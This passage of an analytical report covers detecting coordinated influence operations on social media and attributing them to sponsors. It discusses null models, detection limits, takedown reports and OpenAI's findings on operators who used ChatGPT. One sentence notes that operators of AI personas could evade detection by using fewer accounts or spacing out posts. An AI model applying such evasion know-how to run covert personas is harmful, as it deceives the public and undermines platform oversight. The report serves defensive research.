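A platform's design can also make ordinary activity look coordinated. For *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) collected 24,463 TikTok videos that carried German party hashtags in the two weeks before the 2024 European Parliament election. TikTok encourages users to attach popular audio clips to their videos, so two videos about unrelated subjects can have the same sound. Some users also repost a video in altered form to show that they disagree with it. A detector that matched sounds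 or images could link these people by mistake. The researchers did find better reasons for suspicion that a shared taste in music wouldn't explain, including accounts with similarly structured usernames that were active only around the election.

Even activity that shows strong signs of organization may have nothing to do with politics. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied 4.43 billion reposts on X, from discussions that began with posts X had classified as Japanese. They looked for accounts that repeatedly undid and redid a repost, which puts the same post back in their followers' feeds. In some cases, several accounts that did this habitually had converged on the same post. Most of this activity promoted posts in Chinese characters, which appeared from their text to be mainly commercial spam. The researchers note that behavior alone can't distinguish between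 spam, promotion, political manipulation and a very enthusiastic individual.

According to a survey by Mannocci and colleagues, researchers most often judge whether a suspicious group is authentic by running a bot classifier on its members. This method inherits all the classifiers' errors and doesn't identify paid trolls. The survey also describes coordination that is authentic, spontaneous and harmless as "completely unstudied". Researchers therefore have few measurements of ordinary behavior to compare suspicious groups with.

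### Groups that appear by chance

Clustering algorithms find groups in any network, even one whose links are random. Many studies use the Louvain algorithm, which looks for the division into groups with the highest modularity. Modularity measures how far the number of links inside the groups exceeds the number expected by chance. But every random network has some patches that are denser by chance, and the algorithm looks for groups that capture them. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) points out that random networks can therefore have high modularity, so a high value isn't evidence that anyone coordinated.

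They propose testing each pair of accounts before looking for groups. Suppose two accounts shared the same article. For each time that one of them shared it, the researchers measure how long it took until the other next did so, and they average these intervals. They then create 100 versions of the data with randomized times and count the versions, r, in which the average interval was no longer than the real one. This gives a p-value:

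p = (r + 1) / 101

If none of the random versions brought the accounts as close together as they really were, p is about 0.01. When two accounts have several articles in common, a standard formula called Fisher's method combines the results. For example, three articles that each give a p-value of 0.1 produce a combined value of about 0.03. The researchers then turn the combined value into a score, where ln is the natural logarithm:

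Y = −ln p − 1

If two accounts act independently and the null model is right, their score is 0 on average. A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 2.0, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 3.6.

This approach needs no fixed time window, but it tests only timing, because the randomized versions don't change which accounts shared which articles. Accounts that all promoted the same obscure website on different days would not stand out, although most people would find that suspicious.

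### Four versions of ordinary behavior

To randomize the times, researchers have to decide when an account might have acted if nobody had organized its activity. Iannucci and colleagues compared four ways of deciding this.

| Null model | Where the random times come from | Similar timing that counts as ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | The whole period in which anyone took that type of action | Almost none |
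| Uniform-account | The period between the account's own first and last actions | Being active in the same months or years |
| Account-activity | The same date, at hours when the account usually posts on that weekday | Having similar daily habits |
| Item-virality | The times at which all accounts shared that item | Reacting to the same news |

The chance that two accounts post close together by coincidence depends heavily on when we assume they could have posted. In a simplified example, two accounts share an article two minutes apart. Both have been active for a year and post only between eight and nine in the evening. Half of everyone who shared the article did so in its first five minutes. If each account could have posted at any time in the year, the chance of a gap of two minutes or less is about 1 in 130,000. If both were going to post between eight and nine that evening anyway, it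 is about 7%. If their times are a random draw from everyone who shared the article, it is at least 16%.

The first calculation gives an analyst overwhelming evidence of coordination, while either of the others gives almost none. Analysts who reach these opposite results may both be free of political bias, and they agree about what the accounts did. Their results differ because they hold different opinions about what ordinary supporters do, and each expresses that opinion as a number in the null model.

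Analysts can tell from the data that some null models are wrong. If a model describes ordinary behavior correctly, pairs of ordinary accounts should score 0 on average. Under the two uniform models, they scored above 0 in almost every test, so an analyst who relied on these models would tend to see coordination among people who were just following the news or keeping regular hours. Scores were closer to 0 under the account-activity model, but it doesn't allow for many people reacting to the same post, and ordinary accounts still scored slightly too high when they replied to posts, reposted them or shared links.

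The item-virality model has the opposite fault. Suppose only two accounts shared a certain link, and they did so three seconds apart. The model draws its random times from all shares of that link, so it has only those two times to use. No random version can have a longer gap than the real one, so the p-value is 1. Two accounts promoting an obscure link in unison are a plausible sign of an operation, but their behavior looks ordinary under this model. None of the four models accounts for both daily habits and popular news, and the researchers warn that a model that did might also treat real coordination as ordinary activity.

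### How small a group anyone could detect

Iannucci and colleagues also calculated when detection is possible at all. In their formulas, n is the number of accounts in the data and k is the number that coordinate. The signal, μ, is the average score of the pairs inside the coordinating group, while all other pairs average 0. The table shows the results for 50 coordinating accounts among 10,000. The formulas are approximations that become more accurate as the numbers grow.

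| Limit | Formula | Signal for k = 50, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable test exists below | The smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 n / k² | 0.47 |
| An exhaustive search works above | 2 √(ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) | 0.66 |
| The spectral test works above | √n / (k − 1) | 2.04 |
| The sum test works above | √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)) | 5.77 |

The sum test, the simplest, adds up the scores of all pairs and checks whether the total is too high. The 50 accounts form 1,225 pairs, so they raise the total by 1,225μ. But chance alone typically moves the total of the roughly 50 million pairs in the data by about 7,071 in either direction. The group's contribution reaches that size only when μ is at least 5.77.

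The spectral test looks for one strong pattern in the full table of scores by calculating the largest eigenvalue. It needs a signal of 2.04. An exhaustive search of every possible group of 50 accounts would succeed with a much weaker signal, but the number of such groups has 136 digits, so no computer could finish it.

Below 0.47, no test would be reliable, even with unlimited computing power. The chance of a false alarm when there is no group and the chance of missing a real one would add up to at least 0.34. The total would be 1 for a test that ignored the data, so a test may still be better than guessing. Between 0.47 and 0.66, mathematicians haven't established whether a reliable test exists.

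In a group of independent accounts, 5% of pairs have a p-value below 0.05. Under the researchers' assumptions, that share is about 13% when the signal is 0.47 and about 37% when it is 2.04. An operation could therefore have more than twice the usual share of such pairs and still be undetectable, because the other accounts produce about 2.5 million of them by chance.

The researchers call detection impossible below the lowest limit, easy where the sum test or the spectral test works, and hard in between. When k is smaller than √n, as it is here, "hard" means only that these two fast tests fail, so another fast test might still work. For larger groups, there is stronger evidence that no fast test can do much better, though it depends on an unproven conjecture in computer science.

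Large groups are much easier to detect. If 500 of the 10,000 accounts coordinated, both the lowest detectable signal and the signal needed for easy detection would fall to about 0.06. Examining fewer bystanders also helps. With 50 coordinating accounts among 1,000, the two limits are 0.35 and 0.58, while among a million they are 0.64 and 20.4. An analyst with good reason to focus on a small set of accounts can therefore find a group they would miss in data from the whole platform. An operator of paid trolls or AI personas could try to stay below the limits by using fewer accounts or spacing out their posts.

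### What happened with 26 known operations

Iannucci and colleagues tested these predictions on data that Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) describe in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*. The data cover 26 operations that Twitter had removed and attributed to state actors, plus control accounts that used the same hashtags on the same days. Iannucci and colleagues examined seven types of action, such as reposting, sharing a link or using a hashtag. They call the network for one type of action in one operation a layer. They had 199 layers in total, including some that combined the types.

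They also searched each layer for its densest group, without telling the algorithm how large the operation was. To see whether a group was denser than chance would produce, they shuffled the scores 100 times and repeated the search. The table's last column gives the share of layers in which the densest group contained significantly more operation accounts than a random selection of the same size.

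| Null model | Detection predicted to be easy | Significantly dense group | Group matched the operation better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 91% | 64% |
| Uniform-account | 81% | 96% | 72% |
| Account-activity | 54% | 95% | 56% |
| Item-virality | 36% | 92% | 42% |

The accounts and their posts are the same in every row, so the fall from 84% to 36% comes entirely from changing the definition of ordinary behavior. For layers with a single type of action, the four null models led to the same prediction only 22% of the time. The operations' average signal was 3.43 under the uniform-modality model, 2.57 under uniform-account, 0.73 under account-activity and 0.37 under item-virality. For 50 accounts among 10,000, signals of these sizes would make detection easy under the two uniform models, hard under account-activity and impossible under item-virality.

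Groups dense enough to be statistically significant appeared in more than 90% of layers under every null model, whether or not they were the operation. An investigator who took such a group as proof would often have accused the wrong accounts. The problem was worst when the researchers combined all seven types of action and used the spectral method to pick out a group. Typically, only 4% to 22% of its members belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. Yet the group's average score was 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as the real operation's, so some control accounts were evidently more synchronized than the state's accounts.

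The predictions were useful all the same. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The spectral method had a median F1 between 0.39 and 0.48 in layers where the formulas predicted easy detection, and at most 0.04 where they predicted that detection would be hard or impossible. A detector that caught 40% of an operation's accounts, and was right about 40% of the accounts it flagged, would have an F1 of 0.40.

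Across all layers with a single type of action, the best result was 0.40, under the uniform-account model. The best of 20 methods in the earlier comparison by Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues reached 0.39. The spectral method was given the number of operation accounts to look for, and the earlier study scored whichever group best matched the operation. An investigator who faces a new burst of posts has neither advantage and should expect worse results.

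The limits also rest on simplifying assumptions. The model treats each pair's score as independent, but pairs that have an account in common are correlated. It also assumes a single coordinating group in which every pair is equally synchronized, while a real operation may have several teams with different tasks. It omits dense groups of ordinary users, which clearly exist. Real detection may therefore be harder than the formulas predict. In other cases it may be easier, because most pairs of accounts never share an item and so add no noise. Under the account-activity model, the spectral method beat chance in 18 of the 51 layers where the formulas predicted that detection was impossible.

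### Combining several types of action

In theory, analysts can detect weaker coordination by combining evidence from several types of action. If a group coordinates equally strongly in M types, adding the scores multiplies its signal by M but random variation by only √M, because chance highs and lows partly cancel. Every detection limit therefore falls by a factor of √M. For 50 accounts among 10,000, the spectral test needs a signal of 2.04 in one type of action, but only 1.02 in each of four.

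Iannucci and colleagues found a smaller gain in practice. When they pooled all seven types of action, detection became easy in 18 to 23 of the 26 operations, depending on the null model, and the four models gave the same result for 65% of the operations. But every operation that was easy to detect in the pooled data was also easy to detect from at least one type of action alone. The theory assumes that each pair of accounts can be tested in all seven types, while in a typical operation the average pair had only 1.34 types in common. Different accounts also did different jobs, so pooling averaged the strongest signal with weaker ones.

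Pooling also made it harder to identify the group's members, partly because the pooled data contain more accounts to search. When the algorithm was given the group's size, its median F1 was between 0.02 and 0.19 in the pooled data, compared with 0.37 to 0.69 in the easy layers with a single type of action.

In *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about combining evidence, provided that analysts keep the types of action separate within one network instead of merging them. Their approach found nearly all the groups that appeared when each type of action was analyzed alone, as well as others. But the extra groups are only an advantage if they are real, and an algorithm can find dense groups in almost any data.

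### When cooperation between states disappeared

A dispute about cooperation between governments shows how ordinary accounts can change a conclusion. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined accounts that Twitter had linked to various states and reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among 13 of those states, including between Cuba and Venezuela and between Russia and Iran.

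One study treated any retweet, mention, quote or reply between accounts linked to different states as coordination. Its counts add up to 36,139 such interactions among about 120 million tweets, or roughly three in every 10,000. People who post constantly about world politics will sometimes reply to one another by chance, and the study didn't measure how often ordinary users in the same conversations did so.

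Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, made that comparison with the control accounts from the 26 operations. For retweets and replies, they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

Score = (S / A) × (S / P)

S is the number of times the account retweeted or replied to the other state's accounts, A is its total number of retweets or replies, and P is the number of original posts by the other state's accounts. For example, an account that sent five of its ten replies to a state whose accounts had written 100 original posts would score 5/10 × 5/100, or 0.025. An account that replied to everybody would score much lower. The researchers also compared how often accounts from two states shared the same links, hashtags, retweets and wording, and how often they retweeted the same sources within ten seconds.

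They then tested whether the state-linked accounts scored higher than the control accounts, and found no statistically significant difference for any pair of states in 197 tests. The accounts linked to Qatar and those linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked suspicious in the totals, but the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. Differences at least that large would appear almost half the time if nobody were coordinating. Pantè and colleagues' list of potentially coordinated pairs included neither of the pairs that Wang and colleagues had studied in depth.

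This removes the statistical support for the claim, but it doesn't prove that the states acted separately. The control data cover only seven of the 13 states or combined states in the original study, and they leave out Saudi Arabia, whose accounts had initiated the most interactions with other states. The test also compares whole sets of accounts, so it could miss cooperation between a few accounts. Someone who already had good reason to think two governments cooperated could reasonably still think so, but not because of these interactions.

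### Learning from operations that platforms caught

These studies all depend on Twitter's decisions about which accounts belonged to an operation, and Twitter could label only the accounts it had found. If it found operations partly by looking for synchronized accounts, then detectors that look for synchronization will do well on its data, and operations that hid their timing better will be missing from it. Iannucci and colleagues suspect a similar bias, because the crude uniform models recovered operations best even though they described ordinary users badly.

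That result may have another explanation. Seckin and colleagues had the complete history of each operation account, often covering years. For each control account, they collected up to 100 posts a day, and only from days on which it had used one of the operation's hashtags. Under the uniform-account model, an account could have acted at any time in its recorded history. The chance that two accounts would act within two minutes of each other is therefore about 1 in 130,000 if their histories cover the same year, but about 1 in 360 if they cover the same day. As a result, the same behavior looks far more suspicious in an operation account than in a control account, only because of how the researchers collected the data.

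The labels can be wrong in both directions. A hijacked account may have years of innocent posts from before the operation took it over, all labeled as the operation's. Some control accounts may belong to other schemes. Seckin and colleagues give the example of an operation that used the hashtag #crypto, where the control accounts using the same hashtag could include spammers who work together to manipulate cryptocurrency prices. A detector that found the spammers would be right about the coordination, but they would be scored as false positives on the benchmark. This may explain some of the dense groups of control accounts, though nobody knows how many.

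The control accounts are also an imperfect sample of the people an operation hides among. Some operation accounts never used hashtags, so the researchers had no good way to find comparable users. For a typical operation, the control data include only 31% of its hashtags and 44% of its active dates. Finding users through popular hashtags overrepresents very active users, who collect more links by chance than most people.

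Better tests would include operations exposed by leaks, court cases or confessions. The net neutrality investigation, for example, relied on emails and invoices, which show who took part even if they disguised their timing well.

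## What ties a network to a sponsor

The emails and invoices in the net neutrality case also revealed who sponsored one set of fake comments. Even a perfect coordination detector could not have identified the sponsor. It might show that 50 accounts act together, but a political party, a foreign government and a marketing firm could each run 50 accounts in much the same way.

People often infer a sponsor from the presence of fake accounts. In 2018, the Portland newspaper Willamette Week reported that 63% of the Twitter followers of Oregon's governor were fake. As Kazemi recounts, Portland's mayor cited the article in a letter to the Justice Department that raised the possibility of "foreign conspirators" and asked for an investigation. Kazemi suggested instead that companies selling fake followers make their accounts follow local politicians so that the accounts look like local residents.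 By the same measure, 42% of the newspaper's own followers were fake.

An operation can also involve a person who writes the posts, a contractor who pays that person, and possibly a client who pays the contractor. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that produced political content aimed at Africa and the UK. The activity came from Russia and appeared to be the work of a marketing company. These findings locate the operators and suggest who employed them, but they don't identify the client, so attributing the operation to the Kremlin goes beyond the evidence.

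### The main kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Who can see it | How an operator can hide or fake it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: internet addresses, devices, logins, payments | Platforms, hosting companies, AI providers, police with a warrant | VPNs, borrowed devices, stolen identities | Weak as a single trace, strong when several independent ones agree |
| Behavioral: working hours, language, reused methods | Partly visible to anyone | Scheduled posts, imitation of another group | Better at linking accounts to each other than at naming a sponsor |
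| Contextual: who benefits | Anyone | Posing as the other side's supporters | Weak |
| Direct: leaks, court records, seized servers, prompts typed into an AI system | Insiders, investigators, AI providers | Forged documents, or lies in genuine ones | Usually the strongest, if authentic |

A VPN sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so a foreign IP address may mean only that the user pays a few dollars a month for a VPN. Addresses are more revealing when they contradict a cover story. An operator who claims to be in Lithuania has no obvious reason to log in from a Moscow address, unless the operator wants investigators to blame Russia.

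Shared software can also mislead analysts about who sponsors a network. Twitter used to publish the name of the app behind every tweet. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examined these names for 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. The largest group of similarly named apps had 48 members, each called "erased" followed by some digits. One of them appeared in campaigns associated with ten countries, including Iran and Saudi Arabia. An analyst who treated shared software as a sign of a shared sponsor would have attributed these two rivals' campaigns to the same client. The researchers think that different operators rented the apps from one service, but they couldn't confirm this because the apps no longer exist.

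Other operators disguised their tools. One app was called "Twitter for I phone 0", and another copied the name of a popular app but replaced one letter with an identical-looking Greek one. An app can also implicate an innocent person. Pote and colleagues connected a test account to an online game. The game then used the account to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without notifying the researchers. X has since removed the app information, so outsiders can no longer look for such traces.

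### Inferring the type of actor from behavior

The hours when accounts are active are a popular clue to their sponsor, but they often have more than one explanation. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of whom Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The agency's accounts were busiest between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which the researchers interpret as an effort to reach Americans in the morning. Those hours were also mid-afternoon in St. Petersburg, where the agency had its offices, so an ordinary working day would explain the peak equally well.

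The study mainly aimed to recognize trolls by what they did instead of what they wrote. The researchers treated each user's history as a series of situations and choices, such as starting a thread, commenting on one, replying to someone or waiting. From these they estimated the user's policy, meaning how likely the user was to make each choice in each situation. A classifier then compared the policies. Its best version had a median macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for trolls and for ordinary users) of 94.9%, against 91.2% for a classifier that used the text of the posts.

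The policy methods' advantage over the text method was larger when little data was available. With only a user's first three actions, the simplest policy method scored 91.4% and the text method 74.2%. Trolls often began by starting several threads in quick succession, while most newcomers began by replying to other people. Trolls were also about twice as likely to post again within a minute.

The headline figure slightly overstates the classifier's performance because ordinary users, who are easy to classify, made up 99% of the sample. If the classifier was almost perfect on them, its F1 for trolls was about 90%. It could have scored that by, for example, missing ten of 100 trolls and wrongly flagging ten ordinary users. On a platform where one account in 10,000 is a troll, the same error rates would make about nine in ten flags wrong.

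Even a correct flag would identify only a type of actor. All 99 trolls came from one company, so the study can't show whether trolls from Iran or from a domestic consultancy would behave differently. The company's accounts also varied in behavior. Fifty mainly started threads, 31 mainly commented on them, and the other 18 behaved more like ordinary users. To identify sponsors from behavior, researchers would need to train a classifier on several known sponsors and test it on operations not in its training data.

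### What an AI provider can see

Companies that run AI models have records of what operators typed while planning and reporting their work, evidence that social media platforms usually lack. The operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for instance, asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. Operators who run a model on their own computers leave no such record with a provider.

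On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that hid behind seemingly independent people and organizations: a Russian one it called Dark Clark and an Iranian one it called Bogus Bylines. Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operators' updates to their bosses revealed information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

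The Dark Clark operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators seem to have controlled it through an invented manager named Mia Clark. She hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The center published more than 60 articles, much of it original research. Anyone examining the researchers' accounts would have found real people doing honest work, and only the operators' records linked the center to Russia.

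*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators mainly wrote in Russian, appeared to be in Russia and used VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from there. These facts make a Russian origin very probable. The operators' own claims are less reliable. They wrote that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. But an operator could have read those stories and taken credit afterwards, and OpenAI warned that the operators did claim credit for events they had nothing to do with.

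This habit also weakens the link to a particular organization. OpenAI named no specific actor but pointed to possible connections with Politology, a network that reportedly took over influence work from the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators claimed credit for activities others had already linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, Prigozhin's mercenary group. Members of Politology might do both to boast of their work and monitor its press coverage, but a rival stealing the credit might do the same. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organization was responsible.

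Payment records might help link a network to its sponsor. Lautman describes invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions that investigators tied to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic, though they did not connect those subscriptions to Dark Clark. Only OpenAI could compare any matching account with its own records.

In Bogus Bylines, the operators used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, mostly with small and medium-sized outlets. They wrote their prompts mainly in Persian and appeared to be in Iran. OpenAI thought the activity looked like that of a company running a campaign for hire, but it couldn't identify the company. The logs are evidence of where the operators were, but they don't show who the client was. Iran's government is a reasonable suspect because of the subject of the articles.

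Leaks and internal documents need similar care. Antoniuk reports that Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents, and some of their forgeries circulated online.

### How the FBI traced a bot farm

In July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X. The accounts belonged to a bot farm, here meaning software that creates and runs large numbers of false personas. Many of the personas posed as Americans. One supposed resident of Minneapolis posted a video in which Vladimir Putin said parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania were gifts from Russian forces.

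The investigation began with the domains of the email addresses used to register the accounts. Whoever controls a domain can create as many addresses on it as they like. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that 922 of the accounts used mlrtr.com and 46 used otanmail.com. The person who registered mlrtr.com posed as a Lithuanian and used a Lithuanian VPN, but opened the associated email account from Moscow without the VPN. Google's records linked the registration to a name in Cyrillic and a Russian phone number.

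Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* traces a Google account associated with the domains through a chain of recovery email addresses. The last account in the chain dated from December 2015, and its phone number belonged to an employee of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, identifies the person behind the domain purchases as the software's lead developer.

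This is strong evidence about who built the bot farm. The operators began buying infrastructure in April 2022, so anyone framing an RT employee would have needed to plant an email account more than six years earlier or take over an old one. The traces also came from companies that had no part in the operation.

The Justice Department presented the bot farm as an operation of the Russian government. According to the affidavits, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, created a private intelligence organization in early 2023 with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members included RT employees and had access to the bot farm. But the trail of email addresses and phone numbers led to an RT employee, not to the FSB. Readers can follow that trail step by step, while the department's press release states the FSB's role without giving evidence for it. The affidavits also only had to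 show probable cause, the standard for a warrant, which is much lower than the standard for a conviction. A judge who signs a warrant usually hears only from the government.

### Probability and confidence

US intelligence agencies grade such claims by probability and by confidence. Under their standards, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind the judgment. Analysts have high confidence when they have good information from several sources and low confidence when their information is fragmentary or doubtful. In January 2017, the CIA and the FBI judged with high confidence that Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, and the National Security Agency made the same judgment with moderate confidence.

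Companies have no common scale for confidence in attribution, so readers have to interpret their wording. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) calls some ChatGPT accounts only "potentially affiliated" with an operation from China. In a later report on the "Tech and Tariffs" network, OpenAI noted that one of the network's X accounts had posted the same images as accounts from Nine-emdash Line. OpenAI did not consider this enough to establish a connection conclusively, since anyone can copy an image.

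People tend to drop these qualifications when they combine several findings. Lautman's headline, for example, connects Dark Clark to Prigozhin's old network, now reportedly run by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The claim about the SVR rests on leaked documents, which are separate from OpenAI's logs. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the operators were in Russia, 60% sure that they worked for Politology if so, and 80% sure that the SVR was running Politology in that case. The probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 46%, which is less than half even though each step is more likely than not.

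### Why "who benefits" gives opposite answers

People without access to logs or bank records often ask who gains from the posts. Suppose someone finds crude fake accounts that praise a candidate. Her supporters may think there is a 10% chance that her own side would run an operation this clumsy, and a 30% chance that opponents trying to embarrass her would. If they first thought both sides equally likely to be responsible, they are now 75% sure that her opponents did it. Her opponents may reverse the two estimates and become 75% sure that her own side did it. Both groups can point to a motive, since fake support can help a candidate or discredit her.

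A false flag is an operation designed to look like another party's work. In October 2017, a wave of apparently Russian accounts began following Roy Moore, the Republican Senate candidate in Alabama. Russia had helped Trump the year before, so it was easy to believe the Kremlin now supported Moore. His campaign accused Democrats of arranging the new followers.

In December 2018, The New York Times revealed an internal report from a secret project to help Moore's Democratic opponent, Doug Jones. The project had a budget of about $100,000, and the money came from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. The report described a "false flag" operation to suggest that a Russian botnet was supporting Moore. Hoffman apologized and said he hadn't known what the project was doing. Jonathon Morgan, a researcher who took part, called his work a small experiment and said he couldn't account for the report's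 claim about the botnet.

The report is far better evidence than the accounts' Russian names, and it supports the Moore campaign's suspicion. But like Dark Clark's reports, it described a project's achievements and may have exaggerated them. It shows that people on the project claimed to have run a false flag, but it doesn't establish exactly who created each follower. Jones said he had known nothing about the project and called for an investigation, so even if his supporters were responsible, that wouldn't make him the sponsor.

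### Hamilton 68 and real people called bots

Morgan had also helped build Hamilton 68, the dashboard that journalists cited on "Russian bots". Its makers kept the list of accounts secret and, as Kazemi points out, never revealed how many belonged to Russian state media, ordinary people or bots. At least half of its ten trending topics were almost always popular across English-language Twitter as well. A topic's presence on the dashboard was therefore weak evidence that Russia was promoting it.

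Twitter's staff worked out which accounts were on the dashboard's list and checked them against the company's own data. The journalist Matt Taibbi published their emails in January 2023, after Elon Musk gave him access to internal records. Taibbi reported that the list had 644 accounts, only 36 of them registered in Russia, and that many of those 36 belonged to people or outlets connected with RT. Twitter's reviewers concluded that the accounts were neither clearly Russian nor clearly automated, and that the list included genuine Americans with right-wing views. Yoel Roth, a senior member of its safety team, wanted the company to challenge the dashboard publicly, but it didn't.

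Twitter's reviewers had registration and login data that the dashboard's makers lacked, so their verdict on where the accounts were and whether software ran them deserves more weight. However, Twitter had an interest in playing down Russian activity on its service, and Taibbi chose which emails to publish. The reviewers' verdict doesn't contradict the makers' narrower claim that the accounts tended to spread the same messages as Russian state media, since sincere Americans can spread those messages too. The clearest fault was that the list was secret, so people on it couldn't defend themselves and outsiders couldn't discover how often it was wrong.

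Governments have made similar mistakes. In April 2018, a British government analysis blamed Russian bots for a 4,000% rise in the spread of falsehoods after the Salisbury poisoning and the air strikes on Syria. The accounts it named included @Partisangirl, which belonged to Maram Susli, a Syrian-Australian commentator who regularly appeared on video, and @Ian56789. A day after reporting the analysis, Sky News interviewed the man behind @Ian56789, who said he had no contacts in the Kremlin. The interview was good evidence that a person ran the account. It couldn't rule out that someone paid or directed him, but the government had published no evidence that anyone did.

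### X's location labels

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where each account was based and details such as how often it had changed its username. Platforms usually keep this kind of technical evidence private. Users soon found that popular accounts posing as American patriots were labeled as based in Eastern Europe, Nigeria and South Asia. One of them, MAGA Nation, had more than 390,000 followers.

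Trump's critics took this as proof that foreigners were manufacturing support for him. His supporters found examples on the other side, including a self-described proud Democrat whose label showed Kenya. The label on Republicans Against Trump, which has nearly a million followers, showed Austria and later changed to the United States with a note about a possible VPN. Supporters of Israel used the labels to accuse people of falsely claiming to post from Gaza. One of the accused, the journalist Motasem Dalloul, whose label showed Poland, responded with a video of himself among ruins in Gaza.

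X warned that travel and VPNs could make its location labels wrong. It also withdrew a separate label showing where each account was created, because the data were unreliable for older accounts. A widely shared image appeared to show that the US Department of Homeland Security ran its account from Israel, but X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said it was fake.

Even an accurate label shows only where someone connects from, not who pays them. A foreigner who pretends to be an American voter is deceiving readers, but the motive may be money, since X pays popular accounts for the attention they attract. An operation's public face can also be in a different place from its operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel.

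Each camp's lists also didn't show what share of the other side's accounts were foreign impostors. If each side had 10,000 large accounts and 3% of them were foreign impostors, each camp could publish 300 real examples from the other side, and its followers might conclude that only their opponents had a problem. To compare the sides, someone would have to draw a random sample of accounts from each and check the labels against independent evidence of where the owners were.

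## What platform takedown reports show and what outside audits find

Apart from X's location labels, most of what the public learns from platforms' private evidence comes from takedown reports, in which a platform describes a network it removed and gives its reasons. People on both sides of an argument quote these reports as proof. Outsiders who checked the reports could often establish what the accounts posted and how many people responded, but could rarely test claims about who ran the accounts.

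### From a first signal to a published report

Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) credits the company's own internal investigation with finding one network. Twitter's notes on networks it removed the same year give outsiders more credit. A tip from another company led to one investigation, government partners flagged a second network, and the security company Mandiant had already written about a third.

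Investigators use the platform's private technical data to look for related accounts. Staff then decide which accounts belong to the network and which rule they broke. Two companies may apply different rules to much the same activity. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed overlapping sets of accounts that promoted Western interests. Twitter classed them as "platform manipulation and spam", while Meta called them "coordinated inauthentic behavior", according to Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022).

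Finally, the company decides what to tell the public. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) covers three networks, based in Benin, Ghana and China, and updates earlier reporting on a Russian operation called Doppelganger. An appendix lists threat indicators, traces that other investigators can search for. Twitter used to share more, giving researchers the removed accounts' posts.

The company makes a selection at every step. The public reads only about networks that it suspected, investigated, removed and then chose to publicize.

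### What a count of removed accounts leaves out

If one platform removes 9,000 of its 10,000 fake accounts and another removes 9,000 of its 90,000, both can report 9,000 removals, although the first removed 90% of its fake accounts and the second only 10%. If either reports twice as many removals the next year, its detection may have improved, or people may have created more fake accounts.

The number of accounts a platform removes doesn't show its false positive rate. To calculate that, an outsider would need to know how many genuine accounts the platform has and how many of them it removed by mistake. Successful appeals reveal some of these mistakes, but many people who lose an account never appeal. If the platform doesn't publish account names, outsiders also can't check whether a removed "bot" was a real person.

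Before the 2022 midterm elections, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence stated that the US intelligence agencies it oversees do not assess how social media companies remove inauthentic accounts (ODNI, 2022).

Outsiders sometimes find networks that a platform has missed. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users about US elections. The campaign was still running when the paper came out. This proves that X missed some fake accounts, but it doesn't show what share of them X missed.

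### Six networks in the 2022 midterms

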